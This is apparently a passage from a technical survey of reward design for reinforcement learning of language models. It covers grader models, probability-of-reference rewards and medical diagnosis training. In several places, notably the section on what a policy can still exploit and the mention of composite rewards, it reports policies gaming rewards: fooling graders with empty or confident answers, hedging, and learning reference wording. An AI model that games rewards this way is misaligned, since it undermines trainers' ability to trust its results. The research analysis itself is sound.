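Most of this improvement did not depend on the grader. In the 120-step experiment, rules alone raised the MMLU-Pro score by 6.5 points, and the grader added another 2.0 there and 0.4 on SuperGPQA and mathematics. The 1.5-point difference on GPQA-Diamond is only three questions, and scores on that benchmark are unstable. Ma and colleagues list the same 7B model at 38.8 in one place and 34.3 in another.

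The rules did well even though they rejected most of the answers that Gemini considered correct. A checker that misses most correct answers still gives useful rewards if it rarely accepts wrong ones, and many questions in WebInstruct-verified have numbers or option letters as answers. The choice of benchmarks also matters. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* points out that Ma and colleagues tested their models only on multiple-choice questions and problems with numerical answers. Rules handle these formats best, so the tests would mostly have missed any improvement in free-form answers. Su and colleagues tested on free-form answers and found a larger gap between graders and rules, although their choice of examiner may have inflated it.

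Training on questions from outside mathematics also helped. Ma and colleagues trained a second version of Qwen2.5-7B on only the mathematical part of their data. It scored 2.0 points lower on MMLU-Pro and 4.4 lower on SuperGPQA than the version trained on the full dataset, but 0.6 higher on mathematics. For the 14B model, the full dataset gave better results on every measure, including a 5.3-point lead on mathematics.

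### When a small grader fails

A grader of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters takes much less compute to run than one of 72 billion, but some policies trained with small graders have become less accurate. Su and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a grader without the special training. Under REINFORCE, the policy's accuracy on ExamQA fell from 15.0% to 10.9%. Under RLOO, it fell to 0.3%.

They suggest that the untuned model was underconfident and gave correct answers low probabilities even when its yes-or-no verdict would have been right. That fits the result with GRPO, where the same grader produced 27.1%, as good as the 72B model, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the effect of uniformly low scores. But underconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because rewards that are too small should slow a policy's learning, not make the policy worse than it was before training.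 In the two failed runs, the grader must sometimes have scored worse answers above better ones.

The training fixed this for Qwen2.5-7B, but not fully for other policies. When Su and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on their school mathematics data, binary rewards from the 72B grader led to a score of 49.7%, about the same as rule-based rewards. Binary rewards from the trained 7B grader led to 23.1%, and soft rewards to 40.6%. When Qwen2.5-7B was the policy, trained on the same questions, the small grader had done slightly better than its teacher. A likely reason is that all 160,000 of the grader's training examples were answers by Qwen2.5-7B, so none showed how DeepSeek's model writes. Su and colleagues describe the trends as consistent across the two model families, but these figures don't support that for the small grader.

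Ma and colleagues' 1.5B grader had a similar failure when *Reasoning over mathematical objects* tested it on harder answers such as matrices and piecewise functions. The test used 168 cases in which a rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 had disagreed but two human annotators had given the same verdict. The 1.5B grader agreed with the humans on 82.7% of these cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model not specially trained as a grader, reached 92.3%, and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B reached 95.2%. Of the answers the 1.5B grader accepted, 17% were wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B.

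These differences had a large effect on training. The same study trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 249,000 questions with such answers. Its average score over several benchmarks rose from 13.3 to 31.8 with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader and to 16.3 with rules, but fell to 9.5 with the 1.5B grader. On competition problems with mostly numerical answers, all three graders led to similar scores, between 28.7 and 30.5. The comparison favours GPT-OSS-120B somewhat, because that model also wrote the questions and references. But this does not explain why training with the 1.5B grader lowered the average score, and that grader's false positives are a more likely cause.

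### Training graders on the policy's own answers

If a grader fails because the policy's answers are unfamiliar, the natural remedy is to train it on that policy's answers. *RLLM*, by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, tested this at Meta. The work also forms part of *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the grader was Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it gives a score of 0 or 1.

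They collected 16 answers from the policy to each of several difficult mathematics questions and had GPT-OSS-120B label them as correct or incorrect. From these they made a balanced set of 18,774 examples. They then trained the grader by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever its score matched the label. Su and colleagues had trained their grader to output only the verdict, whereas this method lets the grader develop its own way of reasoning towards one.

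The finished grader then supplied rewards for training the policy on 3,000 problems with answers that rules can't reliably check. The table shows the results when the graders had access to reference answers. Accuracy is how often a grader agreed with GPT-OSS-120B's labels on a separate set of the policy's answers.

| Source of the reward | Grader's accuracy | Policy's average on five maths competitions |
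|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 35.2 |
| Rule-based checker | | 35.7 |
| Ma and colleagues' 1.5B grader | | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untuned | 70.6% | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, untuned | 87.1% | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's answers | 92.4% | 43.2 |

Training the grader raised its accuracy by about 5 points and the policy's score by 2. The policy also improved on physics problems, from 15.6 to 19.4, although its training questions included no physics. Ma and colleagues' grader produced a modest gain this time, so its failure on matrices and piecewise functions does not mean it fails on all difficult answers.

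The table alone can't show that the origin of the answers mattered, because any extra training might have helped. Whitehouse and colleagues tested the effect of origin separately, but only with graders that had no reference. The policy scored 43.4 with a grader trained on the policy's own answers and 41.9 with an untuned grader. With graders trained in the same way on answers from a Llama model or from the larger Qwen3-8B, it scored slightly lower, at 41.1 and 40.4. All the trained graders had become more accurate on the kind of answers they trained on. The differences are only 2 or 3 points on a handful of competitions, but they are consistent with the failure of Su and colleagues' grader with DeepSeek's model.

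The grader also has to be more capable than the policy for this to work. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own answers without references, its accuracy rose only from 56.6% to 56.9%, and the policy did slightly worse than with the untuned grader.

Reference answers made the graders much more accurate. Qwen3-1.7B with a reference was 70.6% accurate, about the same as Qwen3-32B without one (70.3%). But the extra accuracy of the best graders did not improve the policy, which scored 43.2 with a trained grader that was given references and 43.4 with one that was not. A 32B model can solve many of the problems that are hard for a 1.7B model, so the larger grader may not have needed the references. References would probably matter more in law or medicine, where a question can depend on a fact that the grader lacks.

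A grader can also be adapted without retraining. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) starts from the observation that whether two answers match can depend on the question. For example, 1 + 3.14 may be an acceptable form of 1 + π in an engineering problem, but not where an exact value is required. The system keeps a written record of the mistakes a grader makes repeatedly and turns them into rules. It adds these rules to the grader's instructions or code only if replaying earlier cases reveals no new mistakes. People can read and edit the rules, unlike the changes that training makes inside a model. Zhao and colleagues report large improvements on four benchmarks for graders.

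Better scores on such benchmarks don't guarantee better policies, though. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments with medical rubrics, two graders agreed equally well with the three stronger models, with an F1 score of about 0.76, where 1 would be perfect. Training with one of them, Gemma 4 26B, produced one of the best policies, while training with the other, Qwen3-8B, which judged a policy that started as a copy of itself, left that policy worse than before. Agreement did help identify very weak graders. But Plesner and colleagues measured it on a fixed set of responses, and a policy's responses change during training. GRPO also depends on how the grader ranks answers to the same question, which an overall agreement score does not measure.

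## Rewards from the probability of the reference answer

Some methods use the reference answer without a grader. The policy writes a chain of reasoning, software appends the reference answer, and the reward depends on the probability the policy assigns to that answer given the reasoning. If the reasoning about the box problem is sound, "4.9 joules" should be a likely ending. The policy already computes such probabilities when it generates text, so this method needs only one extra pass through the policy and no second model.

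### From exact match to a probability

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, derive their version, VeriFree, from the exact-match reward. Let x be the question, z the reasoning, y the answer that the policy then writes, and y* the reference. The reward is 1 if y is identical to y* and 0 otherwise, and training maximises its average J over everything the policy might write:

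J = E_z [ Σ_y P(y | x, z) · 1(y = y*) ]

Here E_z is the average over chains of reasoning, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Every term in the sum is zero except the one for the reference, so

J = E_z [ P(y* | x, z) ]

The average reward for a chain of reasoning is therefore just the probability of the reference after it, and the policy doesn't need to write an answer during training. Differentiating J with the product rule gives the direction in which to adjust the policy:

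∇J = E_z [ P(y* | x, z) · ( ∇log P(z | x) + ∇log P(y* | x, z) ) ]

The first term makes a chain of reasoning more likely in proportion to its reward. The second trains the policy to write the reference after that reasoning, as supervised fine-tuning would, but with little weight if the reasoning leads to a different answer. Two earlier methods, JLB and LaTRO, always give this second term full weight. Zhou and colleagues object that if the reasoning ends with 7 apples and the reference is 6, those methods still train the policy to write "6" after it.

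VeriFree also removes the noise that comes from sampling answers. Suppose a chain of reasoning gives the reference answer a probability of 0.7. Sampling an answer produces a reward of 1 seven times out of ten and 0 otherwise, a variance of 0.21, while VeriFree gives 0.7 every time. By the law of total variance, the variance of the sampled gradient equals the variance of VeriFree's gradient plus the average variance due to sampling answers. The second term can't be negative, so VeriFree's gradient is never noisier.

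This proof compares VeriFree with exact matching, not with a grader that accepts other wordings. Exact matching was a poor reward for free-form answers in Su and colleagues' experiments. VeriFree has the same objective as exact matching, but it can still provide a training signal when none of the sampled answers would have matched, because some reasoning chains make the reference answer more probable than others.

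Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replacing one answer with another can change how the text is split. Zhou and colleagues cut the response just before the last character of the tag that opens the answer, where the split is always the same. Cutting at the end of the tag instead made training unstable.

### Averaging over the tokens

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so a single unlikely token can ruin the reward. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, compare the token probabilities (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The products are 0.006 and 0.032, a fivefold difference, but the means are 0.54 and 0.55. RLPR uses the mean. It then subtracts the same score computed without any reasoning and clips the result to lie between 0 and 1:

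reward = clip( mean probability with reasoning − mean probability without it )

The following example uses invented probabilities for the reference answer "left ventricular hypertrophy", a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. It treats each word as one token.

| Reasoning leads to | Token probabilities | Product (VeriFree) | Mean | RLPR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "left ventricular hypertrophy" | 0.90, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.856 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
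| "thickened wall of the left ventricle" | 0.05, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.023 | 0.48 | 0 |
| "right ventricular hypertrophy" | 0.02, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.019 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| No reasoning | 0.30, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.162 | 0.60 | |

The third answer names the wrong side of the heart, yet it gets a higher RLPR reward than the correct paraphrase. The policy computes each token's probability given the earlier reference tokens, so the two words after "left" are easy to predict. VeriFree gives both answers a reward close to zero.

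Under GRPO, subtracting the score without reasoning would have no effect by itself, because that score is the same for every response to a question and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group average. The subtraction matters only because rewards are then clipped, which gives 0 to all reasoning that did worse than no reasoning.

RLPR also drops questions during training if the rewards for their eight responses have a low standard deviation, because these questions are probably too easy or too hard. The typical spread changes as the policy learns, so the cutoff follows a moving average of recent standard deviations.

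Yu and colleagues tested each part of the method on TheoremQA, where the full version scored 55.4. Leaving out the subtraction reduced the score to 52.7, and leaving out the filter reduced it to 52.5. Replacing the mean with a measure based on the product reduced it to 33.5, which is below the untrained model's 41.4.

### Comparisons with grader-based training

Both projects drew their questions from WebInstruct-verified. Zhou and colleagues kept about 61,000 questions with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. Yu and colleagues set no length limit but removed mathematics and easy questions, leaving 77,000. The table shows scores before training, after training with Ma and colleagues' 1.5B grader, and after training with the probability of the reference answer. The first three rows are from VeriFree and the last is from RLPR, whose results do not include SuperGPQA.

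| Policy | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.3 / 47.0 / 46.9 | 17.4 / 24.5 / 24.8 | 17.7 / 36.4 / 30.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.2 / 63.0 / 63.5 | 24.7 / 34.3 / 35.1 | 24.7 / 44.4 / 42.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 59.8 / 65.9 / 67.2 | 31.0 / 37.1 / 38.0 | 38.9 / 43.9 / 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3 / 55.4 / 56.0 | | 32.4 / 37.4 / 37.6 |

On MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, VeriFree did about as well as the grader, or up to 1.3 points better. On GPQA, it was clearly behind with the smallest model. The grader was at a disadvantage because Zhou and colleagues kept Ma and colleagues' length penalty. The MMLU-Pro averages combine subjects with different results. At all three model sizes, VeriFree was ahead in physics and law but behind in health and psychology.

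RLPR's lead over General-Reasoner is tiny on the two benchmarks in the table and larger on TheoremQA (55.4 against 52.1). The two models had different training data, so the reward may not explain the gap. Yu and colleagues also trained a model with a rule-based checker, which averaged 52.6 over seven benchmarks, against 53.6 for RLPR and 52.0 for General-Reasoner. As in Ma and colleagues' experiments, rules alone produced most of the improvement.

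VeriFree did less well when Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) later reran it in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, training on 50,000 university-level questions from outside mathematics. With Qwen3-4B-Base, VeriFree scored 58.7 on MMLU-Pro and 29.1 on SuperGPQA, compared with 63.7 and 34.2 for the grader. It also scored below exact matching (62.9 and 33.5), which has the same objective. The 8B model gave the same ranking with smaller gaps. Xiao and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they mention no limit on reference length, although long references are a known weakness of VeriFree. VeriFree also saved no time in their setup, taking 58.7 hours compared with 57.5 for the grader.

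### Other wordings of the right answer

All of these benchmarks use multiple-choice questions or short answers, so they hardly test the assumption that one wording can represent the right answer. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) gives an example where this assumption fails. After a policy had answered a question about a date, its mean log-probability was −0.47 for "25 May 1965" and almost 0 for "May 25, 1965". These correspond to probabilities of about 0.63 and 1, so the reward would depend on which date format the dataset used.

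Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to the references for a mathematics dataset, and performance improved slightly. Diagnoses and legal conclusions can vary much more than mathematical answers, which differ mainly in notation.

Yu and colleagues offer some evidence that the probability still ranks answers well. Human annotators marked eight responses to each of 50 general questions. Yu and colleagues then compared scoring methods by AUC, the chance that a correct response scores above a wrong one, with ties counting as half. Rules reached 0.61, Ma and colleagues' grader reached 0.69, and RLPR's mean probability did at least 20% better than the grader. Part of that advantage comes from using AUC, because a yes-or-no grader produces many ties and a continuous score produces almost none.

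Xiao and colleagues' method gives credit for other wordings directly. It samples 16 chains of reasoning and checks whether those that make the policy's answer likely also make the reference likely:

reward = Σ_j P(a | z_j) · P(y* | z_j) ÷ Σ_j P(a | z_j)

where a is the policy's answer and z_j is one of the chains. For the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference "No", full sentences such as "Quantum physics is not deterministic" also earn a reward. But so do some wrong answers. In a counting problem whose answer is 14, the method gave 14 a reward of 0.752 and 13 a reward of 0.313. Xiao and colleagues present this as credit for being close, although a count of 13 is simply wrong. The method beat the grader on SuperGPQA by 1.0 point with the 4B model and 0.7 with the 8B model, but took 67.4 hours with the 4B model.

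*DARL* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a small bonus to RLPR's reward for answers that differ from the reference. The policy gets the bonus only if its answer is slightly less probable than the reference, because Huang and colleagues take a small gap as a sign that the two agree. A policy that gives "left" and "right" similar probabilities could meet that condition with the wrong answer. Still, the bonus seems to help where many answers are acceptable. On a writing benchmark graded by another model, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.9 with the bonus and 67.5 with RLPR alone, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.6 and 53.5. Huang and colleagues list Llama at 66.3 before training, which would mean that RLPR made its writing worse. But the same table lists identical scores for untrained Llama and General-Reasoner on five of the seven benchmarks, so the 66.3 may be a copying error.

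When a question has several different correct answers, a single reference can't represent them all. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) has the policy write a list of answers and rewards it for covering a known set of correct answers. This solves the problem only where someone has compiled that set.

### Long references and open-ended tasks

The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as the reference answer gets longer. A reference of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003, so VeriFree's reward is almost zero. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which remains usable at any length.

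Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards on two 3B models. On mathematics problems with short answers, all the rewards worked about equally well when the policy always chose its most likely next token. The researchers then trained on mathematical proofs and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the reference text a higher probability. For Qwen2.5-3B, perplexity stayed at its starting value of 3.27 with VeriFree, but fell to 2.77 with the log-probability reward and 2.78 with an average-probability reward like RLPR's.

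However, supervised fine-tuning without any reasoning also reached 2.77. The log-probability reward had cut the reasoning from 226 tokens to about 5, so the policy had stopped reasoning and learned only to imitate the references. Penalising short reasoning kept it longer but made the results worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that JEPO, a related method, beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers after about ten times as much training. Perplexity also measures only how well a policy predicts one proof, so a valid proof by another route would earn little credit.

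For tasks such as creative writing, the reference is only one of many good responses, so some researchers use it as a hint. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a story-writing method that rewards reasoning for making the story's real continuation more probable, without treating that continuation as the only valid one. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) uses rules to check a response for content and style taken from a good reference. The trained model's responses to the same prompt were about as varied as those of a standard instruction-tuned model.

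In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) drop the reference answer because open-ended tasks often have a poor one or none. Their policy compares pairs of its own responses instead. They also trained a policy to summarise news with a reward for word overlap with the reference summary. Its summaries were about a fifth as long as SERL's, which had a 99% win rate against them, judged by GPT-4o.

### What a policy can still exploit

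These rewards don't use a grader, so a policy can't earn reward with an opening brace, an empty answer or a confident phrase that a grader would wrongly accept as a solution. VeriFree doesn't use the policy's final answer. Length also seems hard to exploit. Yu and colleagues found an average correlation of only −0.06 between RLPR's reward and response length, although they measured this on responses from an existing model, not from a policy trained to maximise the reward.

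But the policy now computes its own reward, and it can raise that reward by learning how references are usually worded. Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the average probability of the references and accuracy on MMLU-Pro during training. Both would tend to rise during training anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that higher rewards come from better reasoning. Because RLPR averages probabilities, a policy can also get part of the reward by making common phrases and units more predictable while getting the decisive word wrong.

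Log-probability rewards encourage hedging because they heavily penalize a near-zero probability for the reference answer. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments on the MATH dataset, Qwen2.5-3B trained this way solved 56.8% of problems when it always picked the most likely token, but 44.2% when it sampled tokens. With ordinary binary rewards, the figures were 55.9% and 55.4%.

Errors in the references also remain a problem, because sound reasoning makes a wrong reference less probable and so receives a lower reward. Replacing the reference with the policy's own most common answer is even riskier. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* warns that many responses may agree only because they share a mistake.

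## Training on medical questions

Medicine was one of the first subjects outside mathematics where researchers tried this method. Medical exams provide hundreds of thousands of questions, and many have a short, definite answer, such as the name of a disease or a drug. But a disease often has several names, so exact matching works poorly.

### Exam questions rewritten as open questions

An early example is the model in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024). It appeared in December 2024, a month before *DeepSeek-R1*.

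Researchers collected 192,000 multiple-choice questions from American and Indian medical exams. They discarded short questions and any that three small models all answered correctly. GPT-4o then filtered out questions that might have more than one right answer or that couldn't be answered without the options, and rewrote the remaining 40,000 as open questions, each with a short reference answer.

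Some ambiguity remained. One question is about the most likely cause of a heart condition in a man with worsening breathlessness, a weakened heart and an irregular heartbeat. The reference answer is "chronic supraventricular tachycardia". The heart tracing in the question is typical of atrial fibrillation, which is one kind of supraventricular tachycardia. The answer "atrial fibrillation" would be more specific than the reference, but the grader, GPT-4o, might not accept it. GPT-4o received the response and the reference but not the question.

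Training had two stages:

1. GPT-4o attempted half of the questions. When the grader rejected an answer, GPT-4o tried again, for example by checking its work or taking a new approach. It then rewrote each successful attempt as one continuous line of reasoning, and the policy learned to imitate the results.
2. The policy answered the other half itself and learned by reinforcement learning with PPO. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0.1, and a response that skipped the reasoning 0.

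The 8B model, based on Llama 3.1, averaged 55.4 on seven medical and biological tests before training, 59.8 after the first stage and 63.9 after the second, which used reinforcement learning. The 70B model went from 70.3 to 71.0 and then 73.4. Reinforcement learning produced about half of the smaller model's improvement and most of the larger one's.

Reinforcement learning also helped more when the model had first learned to reason at length. In the 8B experiments, it added 1.1 points to a model that answered directly, 2.6 to one that had learned simple reasoning, and 3.6 to one that had learned from GPT-4o's corrected attempts. The three models' responses averaged 82, 281 and 712 tokens, respectively.

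Chen and colleagues checked GPT-4o's grading by hand on samples of 200 answers. It was correct for 96.5% of first-stage answers and 94.5% of second-stage answers, compared with 70.5% and 74.5% for a program that searched each response for the reference's exact wording. The researchers did not train a policy with exact matching, so the check shows that GPT-4o was the better grader but not how much this improved the policy.

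In another ablation, supervised fine-tuning on the correct options of the original multiple-choice questions left the model's average on five tests almost unchanged, at 58.2 against 58.4 before training. The questions may still be useful, because the model practised no reasoning in this ablation, and reinforcement learning on the same options might have worked much better.

### Rewarding only the chosen option

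Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried that in *Beyond Distillation*. Their model, AlphaMed, reasons about a multiple-choice question and ends with a letter. The reward is 1 if the letter is correct and 0 otherwise. They skipped the supervised stage and trained with GRPO on about 19,000 questions from the same two exam collections. They started from the same Llama models as HuatuoGPT-o1, so the results are easy to compare.

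| Benchmark | Llama 8B | HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | AlphaMed 8B | Llama 70B | HuatuoGPT-o1 70B | AlphaMed 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 78.4 | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| MedMCQA | 56.2 | 60.4 | 64.5 | 72.5 | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| PubMedQA | 75.2 | 79.2 | 80.4 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 80.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical | 58.7 | 63.7 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 76.1 | 79.6 |
| GPQA, medical | 42.7 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 55.7 | 66.7 | 77.5 |
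| MedXpertQA | 13.0 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 21.3 | 26.4 | 32.6 |

AlphaMed outscored HuatuoGPT-o1 on every test at both model sizes, without a grader or reasoning written by GPT-4o. With only 1,200 training questions from the American medical licensing exam, its 8B model averaged 59.0, compared with 58.0 for HuatuoGPT-o1.

This is surprising because lucky guesses are common with four options, and training reinforces whatever reasoning came before them. But no particular line of reasoning makes a lucky guess more likely, so these errors mostly cancel out over many questions. Comparing the letters adds almost no mistakes.

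The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answer format, because the two projects also used different training algorithms and selections of questions. For example, Chen and colleagues removed the easiest questions, while Liu and colleagues kept questions of varying difficulty. When Liu and colleagues trained only on hard questions, they got their best results on MedXpertQA, an especially hard test, but worse results on other tests. AlphaMed was also trained on multiple-choice questions, the format used in all the tests.

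Models can also exploit rewards for choosing the correct multiple-choice option. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025) had to penalise models that named an option without reasoning first.

### What free-form grading adds

AlphaMed suggests that free-form grading may add nothing to exam scores. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test open-ended answers, so their results can't show whether the model would do as well without answer choices.

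Some indirect evidence suggests that models that do well on multiple-choice questions also do well on free-text ones. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) tested 23 models on questions about hospital discharge summaries in both formats and found a correlation of 0.948 between the two sets of scores. But the models varied widely in strength, and a strong model tends to do well in any format. The correlation therefore doesn't show that training a given model on multiple-choice questions improves its free-text answers as much as its multiple-choice ones.

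Free-form answers can also be scored without a language model. In *Med-U1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice, calculation and open questions together, and scored the open answers by the words they shared with the reference. They first tried BLEU, a measure from machine translation. It gave the answer "6:01" a score of 0.01 because the reference was a whole sentence explaining that a fetus at term weighs about six times as much as the placenta. They then averaged two other overlap measures and counted an answer as correct if the average passed a threshold.

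The model's average on three multiple-choice tests rose from 28.8 to 37.8, and its accuracy on medical calculations rose from 22.7 to 57.6. On open questions, one overlap score rose from 20.0 to 39.2 and the other from 60.6 to 73.1. The calculation gain is more convincing than the open-question gains because the open-question scores used the same measures as the reward. Part of those gains could come from the model learning how references are usually phrased.

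Other projects have mixed question formats. *Lingshu* (2025), a project on medical text and images, turned multiple-choice questions with short answers into open ones to make them harder, and balanced the two types in a set of 100,000 examples. *Medmarks* (2026) describes a small training run that combined multiple-choice exam questions, calculations accepted if they fell within 5% of the reference answer, and diagnoses graded by a language model.

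The stronger argument for free-form grading is that it allows training on data without multiple-choice options, such as hospital records, which contain a diagnosis but no list of wrong answers. Doctors also have no such list when they see a patient.

### Diagnosing rare diseases from hospital records

*RSIMed* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to diagnose rare diseases from admissions in MIMIC-IV, a collection of American hospital records. Labelled cases of rare diseases are scarce, so a frozen copy of the starting model wrote more questions. For each training case, it searched 57 million passages from medical papers, textbooks and other sources, then wrote a question and a reference answer based on what it found. The target was questions that the model being trained would answer correctly about half the time.

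A second copy of the model searched again and rejected any reference that the new passages contradicted. If the evidence was inconclusive, it accepted the question. An independent audit rated 84% of the accepted questions as valid.

A third copy graded the policy's answers. The reward has seven parts:

| What earns the reward | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Grade for the answer, from 1 to 5 | 0.25 |
| Exact match with the reference | 0.20 |
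| Final answer in the required box | 0.20 |
| Grade for the reasoning, from 1 to 5 | 0.15 |
| Same disease as the reference | 0.10 |
| Numerical similarity to the reference's meaning | 0.05 |
| Same level of detail as the reference | 0.05 |

Because the lowest grade is 1, a completely wrong answer in the right format still gets at least 0.28. This minimum matters little, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. The exact-match part has more effect, because a correct diagnosis in different words can't score above 0.80, so training still favors the usual wording of the references.

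On 2,452 test cases, the 27B model's accuracy rose from 33.4% to 42.1% after supervised fine-tuning and to 51.6% after reinforcement learning. The 9B model went from 26.1% to 28.8% and then 48.8%. The best result from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was 39.9%, though it had no training on this task.

The steady supply of new questions seems to have been essential. When Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning on either the labelled cases alone or a fixed set of generated questions, accuracy peaked and then collapsed. They argue that a fixed set becomes too easy as the policy improves, but this would explain a plateau better than a drop in accuracy.

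Training on questions written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model, or by any of three other external models produced less accurate policies than training on questions the starting model wrote. Only 22% of GPT-5.5's short-answer questions produced a useful mixture of right and wrong responses, compared with 36% of the starting model's.

### Where developers turned to rubrics

*Beyond MedQA* (2025) notes that open-ended clinical questions can have several acceptable answers and no standard one. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds that a response may be partly correct, or may contain one error with serious consequences. A yes-or-no verdict can't distinguish between these two cases.

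The developers of HuatuoGPT-o1 changed their method for similar reasons in *HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026). They reward correct choices on exam questions and use rubrics to grade open-ended answers, arguing that the quality of an open-ended answer depends on its completeness, safety and communication as well as its facts. GPT-5 Chat wrote the open-ended questions and their rubrics from published case reports.

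They also compared the rewards on the same base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Training only on options produced strong exam results but only slightly better open-ended responses, and training only on rubrics did the reverse. Using both gave better open-ended responses than rubrics alone. This is more direct evidence than the correlation in *EHRNote-ChatQA* that training on options does not fully carry over to free text, although the comparison was with rubrics rather than reference answers.

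The 27B version of HuatuoGPT-3 scored 71.4 on HealthBench Professional, a test with tasks and rubrics written by physicians. Its starting model scored 33.3 and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5. The gains on exams were much smaller. On MedXpertQA, for instance, the model's score rose from 40.8 to 48.1, still well below GPT-6 Astra's 64.4. The model improved most on tests that resemble its training reward. The standard version of HealthBench overlaps even more with the training setup, because GPT-4.1 graded the test and had also labelled the examples used to train the grader.

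Diagnosis training helped far less on this type of task. A version of Dai and colleagues' 27B model trained only by reinforcement learning improved from 29.1 to 30.3 on HealthBench Professional.

Rubrics also need to be correct, and a language model usually writes them. Zhu and colleagues have three different models propose criteria independently, and a fourth keeps only those that all three support. Two medical experts, who did not know which method had produced each rubric, judged the resulting rubrics more clinically relevant than rubrics from one model. However, the method drops any criterion that only one model proposed, even if it is important.

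### Rewarding the next step

An exam question presents all the relevant facts at once, while a doctor has to decide which facts to collect. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes moving from checking answers against fixed ones to training the model in a simulated clinical environment.

Training can still use reference answers. In *MedUPS*, Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026) divided 5,535 published case reports into chronological pieces and trained models to predict what came next, such as a test or a treatment. In one case, a patient's potassium stayed dangerously high despite treatment. The model recommended urgent dialysis, which the doctors in the report had called a kidney specialist to arrange.

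A language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on four criteria, and the reward is

R = (3 × correct + 2 × grounded + specific + complete) ÷ 14

"Grounded" means the answer invents no findings. An answer that recommends the wrong step but is suitably detailed and invents no findings could therefore earn 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43. Accuracy on 2,226 test decisions rose from 55.2% to 66.7% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 47.2% to 57.8% for Qwen3.5-9B. DeepSeek-Chat both supplied the rewards and marked the test, so some of the gain may come from matching how it grades. The reference also records what the doctors did, which may not have been the only good choice.

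Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, went a step further and rewarded the choice of tests. Their 7B policy reads a pathology case, lists possible diagnoses and requests examinations to tell them apart. A 32B grader that knows the true diagnosis looks for it in the list. If it is in position i, the reward is

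R = e^(−i/τ) ÷ Σ_j e^(−j/τ)

where the sum runs over the whole list and τ controls how much the order matters. Before any test results are available, τ is 0.8. If the policy lists three diagnoses, the true one earns 0.73 in first place, 0.21 in second and 0.06 in third. Once results arrive, τ rises to 1.5 and first place in a list of three earns only 0.56. A single correct diagnosis always earns 1, so the policy now has more reason to commit to one. Suitable test requests earn another 0.1, and vague or contradictory diagnoses lose 0.3.

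Hua and colleagues trained on only 959 cases. They report that their model included the right diagnosis in its first list more often than much larger reasoning models did, and was about as accurate in its final diagnosis. Three models that had not supplied training rewards graded the results, and a human expert checked 50 cases.

### Rewarding a whole procedure

Even a perfect check of the final decision may not teach a policy to investigate properly. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tested this with simulated patients. The policy, a 4B medical model called MedGemma, can ask about one finding at a time and must eventually choose an action. The simulator knows how ill the patient is and looks up the value of that action in a fixed table. Each question costs 0.03:

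reward = value of the action − 0.03 × number of questions

There is no grader for the model to exploit. Because the simulator's probabilities are known, Murphy and Saenz could also calculate the best possible strategy. For patients with chest or abdominal pain, that strategy takes 3.9 questions on average.

The study compared this outcome reward with a denser one that also gives credit for informative questions. Each question earns credit in proportion to how much its answer reduces uncertainty about the patient's condition, measured as entropy. A third method trained the policy separately to gather information and to act on it. The study then tested all the policies on the same 60 new cases, with no credit for questions.

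| Training | Average reward | High-risk cases | Moderate cases solved | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Credit for informative questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
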